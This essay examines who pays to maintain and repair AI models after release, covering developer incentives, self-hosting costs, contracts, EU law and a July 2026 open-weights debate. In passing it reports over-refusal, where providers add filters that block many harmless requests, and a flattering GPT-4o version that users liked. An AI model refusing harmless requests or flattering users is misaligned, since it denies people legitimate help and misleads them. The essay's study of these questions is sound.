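DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to the models they publish, so they should be quickest to fix faults that their paying customers notice. V3.1-Terminus fits this prediction because DeepSeek worked on the model's mixing of languages but left a number-format fault that mainly affected people who host the model themselves. This is only one release, and DeepSeek may have had technical reasons for that choice. It also published the repaired weights as soon as it put them on its own service, though it could have kept them from rival hosts for a while.

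theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, found that the early signatories of a July 2026 letter supporting open weights each profit from a different layer of the AI industry. NVIDIA sells chips, Microsoft sells cloud services, and software companies want cheap models to build on. NVIDIA benefits when people run any open model, so it has reason to pay for tools that work with many of them. It has less reason to maintain one old checkpoint, because a user who switches to another model will probably still need chips.

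Developers who release weights to build their reputation will tend to put their engineers on the next model instead of maintaining the last one. A new model that tops a leaderboard brings attention, which helps a company recruit staff and raise money, while a corrected chat template for last year's model brings almost none. A scandal involving an older model could give its developer a reason to maintain it, but only if people blame the developer and not whoever altered or deployed the model.

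*State policy.* Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that governments from Brussels to Beijing promote open AI, and that Washington sees strategic value in advanced open-weight models. Canada's 2026 AI strategy presents open source as an alternative to dependence on a few proprietary systems, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). A government can achieve these aims on the day a model is released, so a policy judged by releases and adoption gives developers little reason to maintain their models. But a government that depends on a model could pay someone to maintain it, as it does with roads.

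Of these motives, hosting revenue comes closest to the closed provider's incentive, though it mostly encourages maintenance of current models. The others usually reward releasing a new model more than repairing the last one, which is consistent with the limited evidence that models on Hugging Face get little maintenance.

### Where a closed provider's interests differ from its users'

A closed provider captures more of the benefit of a repair, but it also keeps the savings from changes that users wouldn't want. Suppose it spends $50 million a month on serving a model and can save 10% by storing the weights less precisely. It saves $5 million a month immediately, while customers get slightly more errors. Most customers would need to run hundreds of tests to detect the increase. If few notice, few will leave, and the damage to the provider's reputation will be too small to deter it from making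 the change.

Providers have a reason not to announce small changes, since customers who are told may test again and perhaps complain. Researchers have found changes to models served under pinned version names, but they have not shown that providers made these changes to save money.

Providers and customers can also have conflicting interests over when to retire a model. Suppose a provider spends $3 million a year to keep an old model running, and 1,000 customers would each have to spend $10,000 to leave it. The provider doesn't bear the customers' $10 million total cost, so it may retire the model to save $3 million, even though keeping it for another year would be cheaper overall. Some customers can prevent this by negotiating paid extensions, but a small business probably can't.

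Some repairs also make a product less attractive. Users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a provider interested only in usage might have kept it. Providers that fear liability or government action can overcorrect by adding filters that block many harmless requests. This helps them avoid a scandal, but users have to put up with the refusals.

### What 2,000 self-hosters pay

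The cost of making a fix can be tiny compared with the cost of using it. Suppose 2,000 self-hosters each spend $5,000 on testing and installing a new checkpoint. That could be 45 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, plus $500 of computing. Together they spend

$$2{,}000 \times \$5{,}000 = \$10\text{ million}$$

The total is the same whether the developer spent $20 or $2 million training the fix. Four such fixes a year would bring the total to $40 million.

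Shared test results would reduce this bill. If the developer spent $100,000 on publishing them, and this halved each self-hoster's costs, self-hosters would save $5 million in total. But the developer would receive little of that saving, so it might not spend the $100,000. A host, an industry body or a government could run the tests instead. Thirty hosts that each spent $50,000 on the new checkpoint would pay $1.5 million in total, and could serve far more people than the 2,000 self-hosters do.

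A self-hoster who expects the fix to be worth less than $5,000 will reasonably skip it. If its value to self-hosters is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, half of them leave the fault in place. This may be fine if the fault is stray characters, because the organisation that skips the fix is also the one that suffers. If the fault is a weak safeguard, other people may suffer too, and the self-hoster's decision doesn't account for their losses.

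Many companies accept these costs because open-weight models are cheap. Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run production work on Chinese open-weight models that are 60% to 90% cheaper than American alternatives. At those prices, a company that would have spent $200,000 a year on a closed model saves at least $120,000, so four $5,000 fixes are a minor expense. A company that would have spent $10,000 saves at most $9,000, which is less than the cost of two fixes. A very small user is probably better off with a host or a closed model.

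Customers of closed models have testing costs too. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* points out that a provider's update can force a business to repeat hundreds of tests. If 2,000 businesses each spent $5,000 on this, the total would also be $10 million. Self-hosters, however, can combine several updates into one round of tests.

### Contracts and indemnities

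A contract can make a party pay for a fault it otherwise wouldn't pay for. The strongest such term is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. If a provider promises to pay when its model's output infringes someone's copyright, it has a direct financial reason to reduce infringement.

Cooley warns that companies that host open-weight models themselves may have no contractual protection from anyone if the output is infringing, harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. Managed hosts may offer that protection, along with support and established security controls. A business comparing prices should take these into account.

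Providers commonly limit their indemnities to intellectual property claims. A customer may recover its legal costs after a copyright claim but get nothing if an update breaks its product. Customers who need repairs by a certain date, notice of changes or a guaranteed period of support have to ask for these separately. A large bank may get them, but a two-person company will usually have to accept the standard terms.

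### What EU law requires

No major EU law outright requires the developer of a published model to keep repairing it. Three laws come close, and each treats open releases differently.

The AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2024) notes that providers must keep the technical documentation up to date throughout the model's life. A provider can do this without correcting the model, though documenting a known fault may make it harder to ignore.

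Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that some of the largest open-weight models may exceed. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties as adversarial testing, risk mitigation, cybersecurity, and monitoring, reporting and addressing serious incidents. These duties are the closest the Act comes to requiring repairs. But the developer of an open-weight model can do little about incidents in copies already in use.

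The open-source exemption removes the first two ordinary duties, the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Open-weight models with systemic risk don't qualify. Models under licences like Llama's, which TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes as restricting commercial use above certain user numbers, probably don't qualify either.

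The maker of a derivative needs good information about the base model to carry a fix over, but the exemption weakens their legal claim to that information when the base is open source. The published files partly make up for this. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) suggests that such exemptions can also influence what developers release. In its calculations, a model's starting performance determines whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition of open source changes the developer's decision more.

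Almost no one who makes an ordinary derivative of a model takes on the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification legally creates a new model. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* gives the Commission's threshold as more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, further training of the same model would have to cover about 5 trillion to reach the threshold, while a company might fine-tune it on 10 million. The modifier may still have duties if it sells a product that other parts of the Act cover.

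Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Their remaining duties, including providing security updates, begin on 11 December 2027. They will then have to handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They will generally have to supply security updates free of charge and, where technically feasible, separately from new features. Separate updates would help a user who wanted one repair from Terminus without its other changes.

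The Act covers commercial software and devices, so it clearly applies to a company that sells a program for running models. Whether it covers the weights is less clear, because it defines software as consisting of "computer code". Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data at that point". He was discussing copyright, but whether weights are code or data matters here too. Even if the weights count as software, the Act deals with weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit, so it would not require anyone to fix a model that flatters its users.

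The Act does not apply to free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as adopting a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and are exempt from fines under the Act. A company that builds open-source components into a product must check them carefully. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it must tell whoever maintains the component and, if it has written a fix, share the code. Volunteer maintainers would then get some fixes from companies that can afford to write them.

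Closed models can also fall outside the Act. A model that customers reach only through an API is probably a service and not a product, although other EU security rules may cover it. The Act does cover remote computing that an app needs to perform its functions, so it probably covers the servers behind a chatbot's phone app.

The new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including AI software that people use over a network, so it can cover closed models. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That defence fails if the defect was the lack of an update needed for safety and supplying the update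 was within the manufacturer's control.

Under the directive, manufacturers may have to pay for harm caused by the lack of an update, although they are not obliged to issue updates. They are not liable on this ground if they supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. Only individuals can claim, so a business whose software stops working after a bad update cannot recover its losses under the directive. Individuals can claim only for certain losses, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of private data.

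Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. But if a company builds such a model into a health app and the app tells a user to take a dangerous dose, the user can claim against the company, even though it didn't train the model. An "as is" clause in the model's licence would not defeat the claim. The company therefore has reason to install any available fix, and to add its own filter if there is none.

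It is unclear whether a company supplies its weights commercially when it gives them away but earns money by hosting the same model or selling chips. Free supply can still be commercial under EU law, but courts have not yet decided the question for model weights. The answer will determine how much liability adds to the third column of the earlier table, where it was zero.

| Law | Whom it reaches | What it requires about fixes | Which open releases escape |
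|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, and very large modifiers | Current documentation; for systemic risk, mitigation and handling of serious incidents | Open-source models without systemic risk escape the documentation duties |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of commercial software and devices | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities now; security updates from December 2027 | Non-commercial open-source software, and perhaps weights on their own |
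| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of commercial products, including software | No duty to update, but liability for some harm from a missing safety update | Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |

### The open-weights debate of July 2026

In the United States, debate has mostly been about whether to allow open releases, with little attention to who maintains them. It intensified when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American ones.

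On 24 July 2026 NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies answered with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers control over their data and models. Closed models have their own risks, because outsiders may be unable to detect their failures and a few providers become single points of failure. The signatories want Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help startups and researchers get computing power.

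The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It responds that many teams can find and repair vulnerabilities, which is true. Outsiders have repaired templates in several developers' models, for example. But the letter doesn't say who will pay these teams, or how a repair will reach people who already have the old file.

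Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left Anthropic as the only leading developer defending the closed business model that all three still depend on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

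In The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, he doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to deliver. In *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), he describes open models as hard to monitor and hard to apply guardrails to. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

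Anthropic sells a closed model, so a rule that made open releases harder could help its business. The pre-release tests it proposes would also apply to its own models, which counts in its favour, although a rich company can afford the tests more easily than a small one. Such tests are particularly valuable for open weights because the developer can't recall a bad release, but they don't help with faults that people discover a year later.

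Besides compute, someone who hosts an open model themselves pays for tests, updates and filters, which can cost more than the compute. Amodei therefore understates the cost when he writes that open models "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them".

Buytaert (2026) argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Model developers control training, testing and release; distributors control what they check and display about a file; product builders control permissions and deployment; and users control deliberate misuse. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for building websites, and supports open weights.

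He compares this to road safety, where the state sets rules for carmakers, drivers and bars. He would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he expected one eventually.

The principle gives sensible answers in many maintenance cases. A host that leaves a faulty checkpoint in place after a fix is available has made a choice and should be held responsible for it. A company that connects a model to its customer database without limiting what the model can do should also be held responsible. The developer should not be held responsible for a self-hoster who deliberately removes the safeguards.

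A developer can reduce its future responsibility by giving up control. A developer that keeps its model closed has to deal with every new jailbreak, while one that publishes the weights can point out that it no longer runs them. Buytaert would presumably answer that the developer controlled the decision to publish, and should have considered then that it could not withdraw every copy. But that argument hardly applies to faults that nobody could have foreseen.

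Drupal uses coordinated disclosure, which keeps a vulnerability private until a fix is ready, and this suggests a duty that model developers could still have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) connects this kind of delay to the release of open models by studying a period in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. A model developer could similarly give a fix to the main hosts a few days before announcing the fault. That would protect the hosts' customers first, but self-hosters would have to wait.

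A developer can still post warnings, link to corrected versions, set an end date for support and publish any weights it has already repaired for its own hosted service. These steps cost much less than retraining, so a law could require them of companies that release models commercially without discouraging many releases. If the public benefit justifies retraining an old model that earns its developer nothing, the people who depend on the model, or their governments, will probably have to help pay for it.
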